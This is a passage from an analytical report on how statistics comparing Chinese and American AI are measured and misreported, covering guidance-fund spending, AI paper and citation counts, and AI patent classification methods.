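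The largest Chinese figures usually come from guidance funds, state-backed investment funds that the two studies excluded from their research totals. A city or ministry announces a fund with a target size, promises part of the money and invites other investors to supply the rest. To attract them, it gives up some of its share of the profits. Luong puts the government's part at 20 to 30 per cent of the target, and says the "private" investors are often state-owned companies and banks.

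The targets can be fanciful. Hubei province announced a fund meant to raise 1 trillion RMB, about a third of the province's annual output. Shanghai's AI fund started in 2019 with a tenth of its $15 billion target. Another $15 billion fund, in Tianjin, was used to make American federal spending on AI research look small. Colvin and colleagues point out that the Tianjin money was local, not annual and not specifically for research, and that the city had announced it without necessarily having it. Much of the fund was for robotics and smart factories.

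Acharya and Arnold tried to work out how much the funds really spent on AI in 2018, making generous assumptions at each step:

1. They identified 48 guidance funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technology. The funds' targets added up to $628 billion.
2. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, which leaves at most $209 billion.
3. Funds invest over many years. China's national semiconductor fund, an unusually fast one, had been investing about 20 per cent of its capital a year. At that pace the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion in 2018.
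4. Most of the funds also backed other technologies. If between 5 and 20 per cent of the investment went to AI, the total was $2 billion to $8 billion.

They considered this range an upper bound and suspected that the true figure was lower. How much of the money came from the government is also uncertain. If a government contributes 25 per cent of a fund's target and the fund raises only a third of the target in total, three-quarters of the capital is public. If the fund raises the full target, the public share is 25 per cent.

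None of this is research spending in the usual sense. A guidance fund buys shares in a company, and the company can spend the money on anything, including, as Colvin and colleagues note, marketing and janitors. A comparable American figure would have to include venture capital, where the United States was well ahead by 2018. Colvin and colleagues estimate that all venture investment in Chinese AI companies came to about $6 billion that year, and the guidance funds' investments were some fraction of that.

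The semiconductor fund shows the same gap between announcements and spending. Commentators often cited $150 billion for China's drive to build a chip industry. By the end of 2017, three and a half years after its launch, the national fund had invested 81.8 billion RMB, or about $12 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since the $150 billion was for a long national campaign rather than a single fund, but only the $12 billion had been spent.

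However, a more recent estimate from the AI Index, which Quartz also reported, is that guidance funds invested $184 billion in AI companies. That averages nearly $8 billion a year over the 24 years to 2023, which is at the top of CSET's range. The central government began to promote these funds only around 2014, so the average for the last ten years could be as high as $18 billion a year. Investment may have grown quickly after 2018, or the newer estimate may count far more companies as AI companies. Either way, this is the best evidence that the Chinese state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI, though the money went to companies and was spread over many years.

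The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles, cites the AI Index's figure alongside a still larger one, $912 billion directed through guidance funds from 2000 to 2023. The larger figure is five times the AI Index's for the same funds and years, probably because it covers every industry. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in U.S. federal AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Those are purchases and research awards, so they aren't a good match for the guidance funds' share purchases either.

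### All research counted as AI research

In September 2018, two months after Jamieson's speech, the leaders of a House subcommittee on information technology published *Rise of the Machines*, a white paper that urged more federal spending (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). It warned that American leadership in AI was "no longer guaranteed". It reported that China's R&D funding had grown by 200 per cent between 2000 and 2015, and that the National Science Board expected China to pass the United States in R&D investment by the end of 2018.

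Both statements cover all research, from crop genetics to aircraft engines. The white paper refers to a chart of "China's rapidly growing investment in AI", but every figure for Chinese spending in the surrounding text is for R&D as a whole. CSET estimated that AI received between 1 and 10 per cent of each part of China's public research budget, so total spending could grow quickly while AI spending stayed flat, or the reverse.

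The Next Web told its readers that China would pass America "in AI R&D spending this year", though the forecast was about total research budgets. The headline of Roll Call's *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* (2018) went further and turned that forecast into one about who would be ahead in AI within three months.

### Three times as much?

Congress heard the same kind of comparison again in July 2023. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for the Pentagon, testified that China was on track that year to spend "roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI". A few minutes later, according to the transcript published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), he left out the word "government" and said that the United States was spending three times less than China. Time reported this second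 version.

Wang's figure for China appears to be IDC's forecast of $14.75 billion. A third of that is $4.9 billion, which is about what the American government was spending. But IDC's forecast covered all purchases of AI technology in China, by companies as well as the state. Wang had therefore compared total Chinese spending with American government spending, as The Hill's writers had done in 2019.

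IDC's figures contradict the version in Time. The $14.75 billion was only about 10 per cent of the world total. IDC's earlier forecast, *China's Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022), ranked China second in the world with 8.9 per cent. The only plausible leader was the United States, so a like-for-like comparison would have put America ahead.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, misreported another IDC forecast. It said that China's spending on generative AI would reach $13 billion by 2027 and that this would be 33 per cent of the world's AI investment. The same article put world investment at $512 billion, of which $13 billion is about 2.5 per cent. But $13 billion is 33 per cent of the $40 billion that IDC expected for all AI in China, so the newspaper had probably mistaken a share of China's spending for a share of the world's. Herman, writing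 for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, repeated the $13 billion and 33 per cent figures as evidence that China was investing "on a historic scale".

### The military comparison

Wang also made a better-supported claim about military spending. According to Defense One (2023), he told the subcommittee that the Chinese military put 1 to 2 per cent of its budget into AI, while the Pentagon put in only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, had opened the hearing by saying that China was spending almost ten times as much on AI as the United States, as a share of its military budget.

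The likely basis is a CSET study from 2021, which used better evidence than the leftover budget lines of 2019. Its researchers examined more than 18,300 public contracts from the People's Liberation Army and state-owned defence companies. They estimated that the Chinese military was spending $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year on AI-related technologies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*. The purchases included systems for tracking American ships and simulating a war over Taiwan. The range falls in the upper part of Acharya and Arnold's guess of $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for military research, although it includes equipment as well as research.

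China's official military budget was then about $200 billion, so 1 per cent is a fair estimate of AI's share. The American percentage is more doubtful. The CSET researchers cited earlier work that put the Pentagon's AI spending at $800 million to $1.3 billion, which does come to between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of a budget of over $700 billion. But the same work found another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems, which Wang's percentage leaves out. Including that money raises the American share to between 0.4 and 0.7 per cent.

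Comparing shares of the budget also exaggerates the gap in money, because the American budget was more than three times as large. In dollars, the Chinese military was spending about twice as much as the Pentagon if autonomous systems don't count as AI, and a little over half as much if they all do. The study relied on contracts that the Chinese military had chosen to publish, so secret programmes could make its actual spending higher. MIT Technology Review had suggested in 2019 that America might be outspending China on military AI, but later corrected the article to use more cautious language about Chinese military spending.

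## Who leads in AI papers, and what does the count mean?

China publishes more AI papers than any other country in every recent count, but the counts differ on when it took the lead and how big the lead is. Citations give a less clear picture of whose papers matter most. A paper is a finished product, unlike a guidance fund that has yet to raise its money, but an analyst still has to decide what makes it an AI paper and which country gets the credit.

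### How to count an AI paper

A count of AI papers depends on which database the analyst uses and which languages it includes. Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, covers peer-reviewed work. OpenAlex, a free catalogue, also includes preprints, which researchers post online before or without review. CSET merges several databases into a corpus of more than 260 million academic items, according to Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025). Chinese researchers publish in both English and Chinese, so an English-only count misses part of their work.

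The simplest way to find the AI papers in a database is to search for keywords such as "deep learning". This has poor recall, meaning it misses many AI papers, because they use other terms. It can also have poor precision, meaning some of the papers it finds aren't about AI. In education research, for example, "deep learning" means studying a subject thoroughly. Most analysts now use a classifier, a program that uses a paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI or not, but classifiers also make mistakes. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) gives the accuracy of the Scopus data as 84 per cent, up from 80 per cent before a change of method.

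Countries get credit according to where the authors work, so a paper by Chinese citizens at Stanford counts as American. Joint papers are harder to credit. If two researchers in America and one in China write a paper together, whole counting gives each country one paper, while fractional counting gives America two-thirds of a paper and China one-third.

CSET and the AI Index both use whole counting. This affects the comparison between China and America because they write more AI papers together than any other pair of countries, about 9,660 in 2021 according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). If China had 100 papers and America had 60, including 20 joint papers, counting those in full for both countries would put China ahead by 67 per cent. Splitting them equally would make the totals 90 and 50, a lead of 80 per cent.

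### When did China take the lead?

American officials noticed China's rise in AI research before China had published its AI plan. In October 2016 the White House released the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which counted journal articles in the Web of Science database that mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural network". The number of such articles had grown about sixfold between 2013 and 2015, and the United States no longer published the most. It had also lost the lead in articles cited at least once, a standard researchers can meet by citing themselves. The Washington Post reported the results under the headline "China has now eclipsed us in AI research", although the keyword search covered only one AI technique.

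Counts of all AI papers give several other dates for when China passed the United States. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (March 2019), Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, analyzed more than two million papers and put the date at 2006. The AI Index has given both earlier and later dates.

| Count | What it covered | When China passed the United States |
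| --- | --- | --- |
| Allen Institute for AI, 2019 | All AI papers | 2006 |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | Journal papers | Briefly in 2004, then again in 2017 |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | Conference papers | 2019 |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | Citations of journal papers | 2020 |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | Citations of conference papers | Not by 2020 |
| Stanford HAI, 2022 edition | English-language journal papers | 2010 or earlier |

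Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between journals and conferences. In most sciences, journals publish the important work, but in AI many of the best-known papers first appear at conferences. Jack Clark, then co-director of the AI Index's steering committee, said in IEEE Spectrum's *15 Graphs You Need to See to Understand AI in 2021* (2021) that China "has a stated policy of getting journal publications". A count of journal papers therefore favours China. American researchers did better at conferences, with 40.1 per cent of the world's AI conference citations in 2020, compared with 11.8 per cent for Chinese researchers.

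Clark nevertheless concluded from the 2021 edition's publication data that the two countries had become "peer nations with one another on AI development", as Stanford HAI's *The 2021 AI Index* (2021) reports. That may have been a fair summary of journal research, but it was a generous reading of the conference data. Neither measure covers the systems that companies build without publishing a paper.

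### Scoring the 2019 projection

Cady and Etzioni expected readers to object that many Chinese papers were poor, so they also looked at the most-cited ones. America's share of the top 10 per cent had fallen from 47 per cent in 1982 to 29 per cent in 2018, while China's had risen to more than 26 per cent. They extended the trends and projected that China would overtake America in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, in the top 10 per cent in 2020, and in the top 1 per cent by 2025.

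The projection for the top 10 per cent was right, or possibly put the date a little too late. In January 2023 Nikkei Asia, using Elsevier's data, reported that China accounted for 7,401 of the most-cited 10 per cent of AI papers in 2021, about 70 per cent more than the United States. Nikkei used a different database, so its count doesn't establish the exact year China took the lead.

The projection for the top half is harder to check because later counts don't use that group. The closest substitute is total citations. China passed the United States in journal citations in 2020, a year later than projected, but was still far behind in conference citations.

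It is not yet clear whether the projection for the top 1 per cent was right. Papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations, and CSET found that the leader in the top 1 per cent depends on how analysts define AI. The 2026 AI Index uses a much narrower measure, the 100 most-cited papers of each year, or about 0.04 per cent of the total.

| Year of publication | Papers with American authors | Papers with Chinese authors | American lead |
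| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 5 |

If the trend continued, China would have moved ahead with the papers of 2025, the year Cady and Etzioni gave for the top 1 per cent. Their forecasts were good overall, especially for ones made by extending lines on a chart. But they forecast citations, and "China May Overtake US in AI Research" is a broader claim.

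### One year, several totals

The AI Index has changed its data and methods so often that its editions give very different totals for the same year. The first figure for 2021 appeared in the 2022 edition. The next three editions were the *Artificial Intelligence Index Reports* of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Edition | Source and method | AI papers of 2021 | AI papers of 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
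| 2022 | CSET's corpus, classifier, English only | 334,497 | – |
| 2023 | CSET's corpus, with Chinese-language papers added by keyword | 496,010 | – |
| 2024 | CSET again, with different sources and a different method, English and Chinese | about 240,000 | 242,290 |
| 2025 | OpenAlex, a new classifier, English only, computer science only | not stated | about 203,000 |

The two rounded figures come from working backwards from the growth rates that Stanford HAI published.

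Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the total for 2021 rose by 48 per cent. Some of the increase came from papers that databases added late, since the 2022 edition came out only three months after the year ended. Most of it probably came from a change in definitions. Journal papers accounted for three-quarters of the increase, and the number of theses jumped from about 1,100 to almost 30,000, which late records alone could hardly explain.

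The total then fell by more than half in the 2024 edition. CSET had changed the list of databases in its corpus, according to a note in the appendix. Stanford HAI told readers that the numbers "differ slightly" from the previous year's. A journalist who compared the 2023 edition's figure for 2021 with the 2024 edition's figure for 2022 could have reported that AI research had fallen by 51 per cent in a year, when it grew by 1.1 per cent if both years are counted by the same method.

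These changes also affected the comparison between countries. China's share of the journal papers published in 2021 was 31.0 per cent in the 2022 edition and 39.8 per cent in the 2023 edition. America's share fell from 13.7 to 10.0 per cent, even though the number of American papers counted rose from roughly 24,000 to 29,000. The number of Chinese papers more than doubled, to about 117,000. Adding Chinese-language papers was reasonable, since they are research too, but it gave China a much larger lead for the same year.

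The 2021 figures for conference citations changed even more. America led China by 29.5 to 15.3 per cent in the 2022 edition, but by only 23.9 to 22.0 per cent in the next. An extra year of citations may explain some of the change, and the wider coverage probably explains much of the rest.

The totals have been steadier since the AI Index moved to OpenAlex. The 2025 edition gives 242,740 papers for 2023, and the growth rate in the 2026 edition implies almost exactly the same number. The 6.3 per cent increase in 2024, to about 258,000, is therefore probably real. The totals cover only computer science, so they still leave out some work that uses AI in other fields, such as the social sciences.

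### 17.8 or 23.2 per cent?

When the 2026 edition came out, the press gave two different figures for China's share of AI publications. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave 23.2 per cent, while *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), from CIW, a newsletter on Chinese innovation, gave 17.8 per cent.

The 2026 edition's figure is 17.8 per cent, for papers published in 2024. The 23.2 per cent figure is from the 2025 edition, for papers published in 2023. The Next Web put it in the same sentence as China's 20.6 per cent of citations, which is from the 2026 edition, without saying that the two figures came from different editions and covered different years.

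Someone who knew the right years could still wrongly conclude that China's share had dropped by more than five percentage points. The databases don't always record where authors work, and Stanford HAI includes papers with no known country in the total. These papers made up 20.7 per cent of the total in 2023 and 39.3 per cent in 2024, an increase that Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the records.

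| | Papers of 2023 | Papers of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's share of all papers | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| America's share of all papers | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| Papers with no known country | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| China's share of papers with a known country | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| America's share of papers with a known country | 11.6% | 12.0% |

The last two rows show each country's share divided by the share of papers whose country is known. For China in 2024, using the shares before rounding, 17.76 divided by 60.75 gives 29.2 per cent, the same as the year before. The calculation would be wrong if the country were missing more or less often for Chinese papers than for others. But there is no good evidence here that China's share fell, and America's apparent decline also disappears after this adjustment.

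*China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, opened by correctly reporting that China ranked first in publication volume and citations. Europe was close behind in citations, with 19.5 per cent to China's 20.6, and America had 12.6 per cent.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a web summary, says under the heading "China leads in research" that China's share of the 100 most-cited papers grew from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. It doesn't mention that America had more, with 46.

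Even that American lead may depend on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. The AI Index lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top 100 papers in 2024. Some of those must also have authors in mainland China, so adding Hong Kong's total to the mainland's would count them twice. But if more than five had no mainland author, mainland China and Hong Kong together would be ahead of America.

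### Citing your compatriots

Citations are supposed to separate influential papers from trivial ones. One common method compares each paper's citations with the average for papers of the same year, field and type. A score of 1.0 is average, and a score of 0.75 means 25 per cent fewer citations than average. A simpler method divides a country's share of citations by its share of papers. With the 2026 figures, this suggests that the average American paper received about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. China leads in total citations because it has so many more papers.

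Researchers tend to cite people from their own country, a habit called home bias. They meet their compatriots at conferences, read the same language and know each other's work better. Home bias helps large countries most, because their researchers have more compatriots to cite them.

In China, official targets may add to the effect. Richard Yarrow, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in The Wire China that many Chinese universities had tried to raise citation counts regardless of the consequences, and that academic politics affected whom researchers cited. He quoted a prominent Chinese scientist who had predicted in 2012 that China would soon be first in both papers and citations. The scientist said Chinese researchers could easily raise the citation rate by citing "among ourselves", and doubted that the country's scientific ability would grow as fast.

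*Paper Tiger? Chinese Science and Home Bias in Citations* (2024), by the economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay, compares the citations a country's papers receive from home with the number expected if only the size of its research output mattered. For example, if a country produces a fifth of the world's research, about a fifth of the citations to its papers should come from home. If half do, the extra citations count as home bias.

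They found that China had the largest home bias of any major country, in nearly every scientific field they studied. After they adjusted the citation counts for home bias, China ranked fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The ranking covers science in general, and China's position in AI could well be stronger.

Chinese work gets excess citations at home, but foreigners may also cite it too little. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022), an earlier study by the same economists, examined papers by elite chemists. American researchers cited the Chinese papers half as often as papers from other foreign countries. The gap was still 28 per cent after the economists controlled for research quality.

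If something similar is true of AI, Chinese researchers raise China's total in the usual citation counts by citing one another, while Americans lower it by overlooking good Chinese papers. Correcting only for the domestic citations would give a fair measure of China's influence abroad but underrate the quality of Chinese research.

### A reversal in responsible-AI research

People now also use paper counts to compare how much countries care about safety. The AI Index searches for keywords in papers accepted at six conferences, four on AI in general and two on AI ethics and fairness. Its "responsible AI" category covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. In 2024 the United States had 788 such papers and China had 322. In 2025 the United States had 394 and China had 812.

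Stanford HAI called the reversal "sharp" but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. That is a weak explanation, because China already had the overall lead in 2024, when it was far behind in responsible AI. CIW went further and described China's jump as a "structural shift in research focus", which one year of data can't establish.

The swing is strangely large for a field that grew by only 19 per cent, from 1,278 papers to 1,521. America's count fell by exactly half, while China's rose to two and a half times its previous level. If the national figures count each paper once per country, the number of papers with no American author rose from 490 to 1,127 in a year. None of the four topics grew by more than 33 per cent, so a boom in a single subject can't explain the swing.

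Part of the change may be real. Chinese universities have many AI researchers, and work on subjects such as protecting the privacy of training data is close to ordinary machine learning, so a group could move into it quickly. It is much harder to see why American researchers would abandon half of their work on these subjects within a year, since research projects and doctoral degrees last longer than that.

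A simpler explanation, at least for part of the swing, would be that the AI Index changed how it assigned papers to countries. Missing records could have lowered the American total, as they did in the general publication data, but they wouldn't have raised the Chinese one. The 2025 count can't have credited only first authors, because the totals for the ten leading countries add up to 1,811, more than the total number of papers. A mistake in one year's data is also possible, and the exact halving is a good reason to look for one. Anyone with the list of papers could settle this by applying one method to both years.

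Even if the swing is real, it doesn't mean that Chinese companies have become more careful than American ones. The count covers papers found by keyword, most of them from universities, and a company can ignore them all when it releases a model. Developers in either country can also use a published method for making models harder to misuse, wherever it was developed, so a rise in China's count isn't necessarily a loss for America.

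## What do AI patent counts measure?

Patent counts measure how often inventors applied for or obtained a legal right, which is only loosely related to how much they invented. They also show some of China's largest leads among the statistics cited in the debate.

In January 2019 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, published a study of more than 340,000 AI patent applications. China came first in filings. WIPO's director general, Francis Gurry, said that China and the United States "have stolen the lead", and China Daily's *AI crown contest heats up* (2019) presented the results as a global competition to dominate AI. But the title of WIPO's press release (2019) named two American companies, IBM and Microsoft, as the leaders. Both rankings can be right, because China's total is divided among many companies and universities.

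The study also found that applicants later filed abroad only 4 per cent of the AI applications they had first filed in China, compared with 32 per cent of those first filed in the United States.

### Applications, grants, families and citations

A patent application describes an invention and claims rights over it. The patent office usually publishes the application after 18 months, and grants a patent if an examiner decides the invention is new, useful and not obvious. Only a grant lets the owner stop others from using the invention. In China, applicants have three years to request an examination before the application lapses, so a count of recent applications includes many that no examiner has read.

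A patent is valid only in the territory of the office that granted it, so someone who wants protection in three countries has to file in all three. Analysts group the resulting documents into one patent family. *Patents and Artificial Intelligence* (Thomas and Murdick, 2020) describes CSET's first AI patent database, which held 287,532 documents from 2000 to early 2020. These were 230,855 applications and 56,677 grants, which formed 155,770 families. A reader could mistake any of these four numbers for the world's total of AI patents.

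The choice of what to count can change which country leads. Suppose Chinese and American inventors each file 100 inventions at home first, then file 4 and 32 of them, respectively, in one other country. The two countries tie at 100 patent families each, but the United States leads by 132 to 104 in applications and by 32 to 4 in families with a foreign filing. At WIPO's rates, China would need eight times as many first filings as the United States to match it on the last measure.

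Many analysts prefer to count patents filed abroad, because filing abroad is expensive and a second office has to examine the invention. *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data*, an article on China IPR, a blog about Chinese intellectual property, gives figures for all technologies in 2023. Chinese applicants filed 49,740 invention applications in the United States that year. This was only about 3 per cent of what they filed at home, but it was more than the 40,380 that American applicants filed in China.

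A country's total also depends on whether patents are counted by the inventor's country or by the patent office's. In 2019 domestic applicants filed almost 90 per cent of the applications at the Chinese office but only 48 per cent of those at the American one. A count by office therefore credits the United States with a lot of work by Canon, Samsung and other foreign companies.

Forward citations are the references that later patents make to an earlier one. Analysts use them as a sign of influence, although they take years to build up and have the same home bias as citations of papers.

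### Subsidies and "trash"

Chinese governments at several levels have paid people to apply for patents, and officials have set targets for the number of filings. *What Can Patent Data Reveal about U.S.-China Technology Competition?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Chinese filings peak at the end of the year. Some researchers take this as a sign that firms split up their inventions to meet a quota. The paper also cites a Chinese official who said in 2019 that about 90 per cent of the country's patents were probably "trash".

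Grant rates gave some support to this view. In 2017 the Chinese office granted 26 per cent of applications from residents and 68 per cent of those from foreigners, while in the United States the rate was just over 50 per cent for both groups. By 2019 the Chinese office was granting 45 per cent of all the applications it examined, so Thomas and Murdick thought the problem might be easing.

Only about 3 per cent of China's AI patents were "utility models", a cheaper kind of patent with a lighter examination. Utility models outnumber full invention patents in China's system as a whole, but they can't protect software or methods. The common objection that they inflate China's patent counts therefore hardly applies to AI.

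The newest count of granted AI patents gives China 183,302 in 2023 and the United States 48,197. If subsidies had inflated the Chinese figure by 20 per cent, the true figure would be about 153,000, still more than three times the American one. If 90 per cent of the Chinese patents were worthless and all the American ones were good, the United States would lead by more than two to one, but that assumption is unrealistic because plenty of American patents are worthless too.

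### Four ways to find an AI patent

Neither country's patent office has an official category for AI, so researchers have to pick out the AI patents themselves. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of doing this on the same American patents, granted from 1990 to 2019.

| Method | What makes a patent count as AI | Patents found |
| --- | --- | --- |
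| Keywords | Terms connected with neural networks, robotics and language processing | 54,000 |
| WIPO | Keywords and patent classes covering software and hardware | 159,000 |
| Scientific citations | References to AI research | 178,000 |
| US Patent and Trademark Office | A classifier trained to recognise eight fields of AI | 595,000 |

The largest total was eleven times the smallest. Together the methods found 732,000 different patents, but only about 10,000 of them, or 1.37 per cent, appeared in all four sets. The patent office's method and the citation method showed that AI patenting had slowed in recent years, while the other two showed it accelerating. Estimates of AI's share of all American patents in 2019 ranged from 3 to 17 per cent.

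Hötte and colleagues did not try to pick the best method. The narrow methods are useful for studying the techniques behind recent AI, while the patent office's method is useful for studying how widely AI has spread into other inventions. Headlines rarely make clear which of the two a patent count measures.

### A correct total made of wrong patents

The US Patent and Trademark Office released its dataset in 2021. To check it, patent examiners labelled 368 documents that had not been among the training examples. The classifier's precision on these was 40.5 per cent, so most of the documents it flagged were not AI, and its recall was 37.5 per cent, so it missed most of those that were. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, explain why such a classifier can nevertheless produce a good total. The number of correctly flagged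 patents equals the true count times recall, and it also equals the measured count times precision. Therefore:

measured count = true count × recall ÷ precision

If there are 10,000 AI patents and a classifier has precision and recall of 40 per cent, it finds 4,000 of them. Those 4,000 are 40 per cent of everything it flags, so it flags 10,000 patents, which is the correct total. But 6,000 of the flagged patents are not AI patents, and the classifier misses 6,000 that are.

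With the dataset's actual scores, the measured total would be 93 per cent of the true one. Such a count is good enough to chart how fast AI patenting is growing, provided the errors stay constant, but it is much less useful for finding out who owns the patents or what they are worth.

Comparing AI patent counts between countries requires the error rates to be the same in both. If recall is 90 per cent for both countries, but precision is 90 per cent for American patents and 60 per cent for Chinese ones, the American total is correct and the Chinese total is 50 per cent too high.

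Pairolero and colleagues, most of whom work at the patent office, rebuilt the classifier with a newer language model and harder training examples. The new version flags about 50 per cent more documents a year. On a sample of just 30 documents where the two versions disagreed, the new one had a precision of 68 per cent and a recall of 79 per cent, compared with 50 and 21 per cent for the old one. In a second check, three reviewers each read 100 documents that only the new version had flagged. One reviewer accepted 59 per cent of them as AI and another only 20 per cent.

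People also find it hard to decide whether a patent counts as AI. In the original evaluation, the examiners achieved a precision of only 34.8 per cent on documents outside the training set. Many patents describe a device that takes in a signal and responds to it, and reasonable people disagree about when that amounts to AI.

### A classifier trained on American patents

The 2023 figures come from *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Fang and colleagues further trained PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patent texts, on examples from the American patent office. Some of these examples are "seeds", patents that several classification systems all place in a field of AI. The others are "anti-seeds", drawn at random from patents with no family or citation link to the seeds. Fang and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each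 of the eight fields on four-fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest.

The test set had 2,465 examples, one in five of them AI patents. The published scores imply that the classifiers found 449 of the 492 AI patents and wrongly flagged 14 other patents, for a precision of 97.0 per cent and a recall of 91.3 per cent. Fang and colleagues compare these figures with the patent office's 40.5 and 37.5 per cent. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy, calls the result the first reliable comparison of the two countries.

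The two pairs of scores come from very different tests, however. Anti-seeds are patents chosen because they are far from AI, so telling them from seeds is easy. The patent office's scores come from documents outside both groups, where the borderline cases are. Nobody has published a score for the new classifier on those 368 documents. It is probably better than the old one, since the patents that it alone flags have closer citation links to undisputed AI patents, but the improvement must be smaller than the gap between the scores. It may hardly affect the total, because by the formula above, the new classifier's count would be 94 per cent of the true count and the old one's 93.

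The national totals include every patent that at least one of seven classifiers flags, so the classifiers' mistakes add up. (Fang and colleagues dropped the eighth classifier, for evolutionary computation, because it had too few examples.) On the test examples, the seven rates of wrongly flagging non-AI patents sum to about 5 per cent. At that rate, roughly a fifth of the Chinese patents in the 2023 count would be mistakes.

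The classifier has no accuracy score for Chinese patents. Fang and colleagues ran it on English versions of the abstracts and claims, and checked the results indirectly. The Chinese patents it flagged cited American AI patents much more than other Chinese patents did, and used similar vocabulary. This shows that the flagged patents really do differ from other Chinese patents, but it doesn't show what share of them are about AI. A hand-labelled sample could measure that.

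A classifier's score also depends on whose definition of AI the labels follow. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation* (2025) counts 2,356,204 AI patent records worldwide, eight times as many documents as CSET's database had in 2020, and reports 99.2 per cent recall on 6,000 records that six experts labelled. Wu, Min and colleagues also outperform the patent office in *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, using their own training labels. A classifier can follow one definition almost perfectly and still disagree with one that follows another. Fang and colleagues adopted the patent office's broad definition, and one of their examples of a "planning" patent is a controller that adjusts a computer chip's cooling.

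### Ahead in numbers, still learning from America

By this count, China has granted more AI patents a year than the United States since 2020, and 3.8 times as many in 2023. It is hard to imagine an error large enough to reverse the 2023 lead, since nearly three-quarters of the Chinese patents would have to be mistakes and none of the American ones. From 2010 to 2023, the two offices granted almost the same number in total, with 659,504 in the United States and 651,629 in China.

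China leads in AI patents mainly because it grants more patents overall. Its office granted 895,488 patents of all kinds in 2023, 3.9 times the American total in the same data. AI accounted for 20.5 per cent of Chinese patents and 21.2 per cent of American ones. In 2014 the shares were 3 and 15 per cent, so China has caught up with the United States on this measure but has not overtaken it.

Fang and colleagues then estimated the patents' value from how a company's share price moved, compared with the market, when it obtained a patent. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries and in every field they examined. This is good evidence against the idea that Chinese companies file AI patents only to collect subsidies. But it covers only companies listed on a stock exchange, whose patents may well be better than average. SCCEI extends the finding to patents held by Chinese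 universities, though this method can't value those patents because universities have no share price.

Private Chinese companies cite a typical university AI patent less than half as often as a typical AI patent from another private company, according to citation scores calculated by Fang and colleagues. Their paper nevertheless reports that private companies are more likely to cite AI patents from the state sector, with a score of 0.533, than those of other private companies, with 0.467. The scores don't support that reading, because 0.533 is the sum of the scores for two groups, universities (0.212) and state-owned companies (0.321). The scores adjust for how many patents each group owns and add up to 1 across the three groups, so a company with no preference would score 0.333 for each group and 0.667 for the two state-sector groups combined.

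The study's evidence on cross-border learning is stronger. Fang and colleagues compared how often Chinese and American patents cite each other with how often they cite patents from their own country, adjusting for the number available in each. Citations in both directions have become more common since 2005, despite the political tension. Compared with other patents from the same country, Chinese AI patents cite American work more often, and American AI patents cite Chinese work less often.

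### China's share in the AI Index

Press reports in 2026 put China's share of the world's AI patents at either 69.7 or 74.2 per cent. Both figures come from the AI Index: 69.7 per cent is from the 2025 edition and covers patents granted in 2023, while 74.2 per cent is from the 2026 edition and covers those granted in 2024. The same mix-up of editions produced two different figures for China's share of AI publications.

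Stanford HAI also publishes measures on which China does less well, or is well behind.

| Measure | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | about 98,000 | about 15,900 |
| Share of world total, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Grants per 100,000 inhabitants, 2024 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Share of forward citations, patents of 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Patents still without a citation after ten years | 44% | 19% |

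South Korea leads in grants per person, with 14.3 per 100,000 inhabitants. America's share of citations is partly due to the age of its patents, because the United States granted a much larger share of the older ones, which have had more time to be cited. The last row covers the same number of years for each patent, so age doesn't explain it.

China's lead in grants is about six to one in the AI Index, compared with 3.8 to one in the count by Fang and colleagues for the year before. The AI Index's American total is about a third of theirs and its Chinese total about half, so it evidently counts far fewer patents as AI, and this reduces the American total more.

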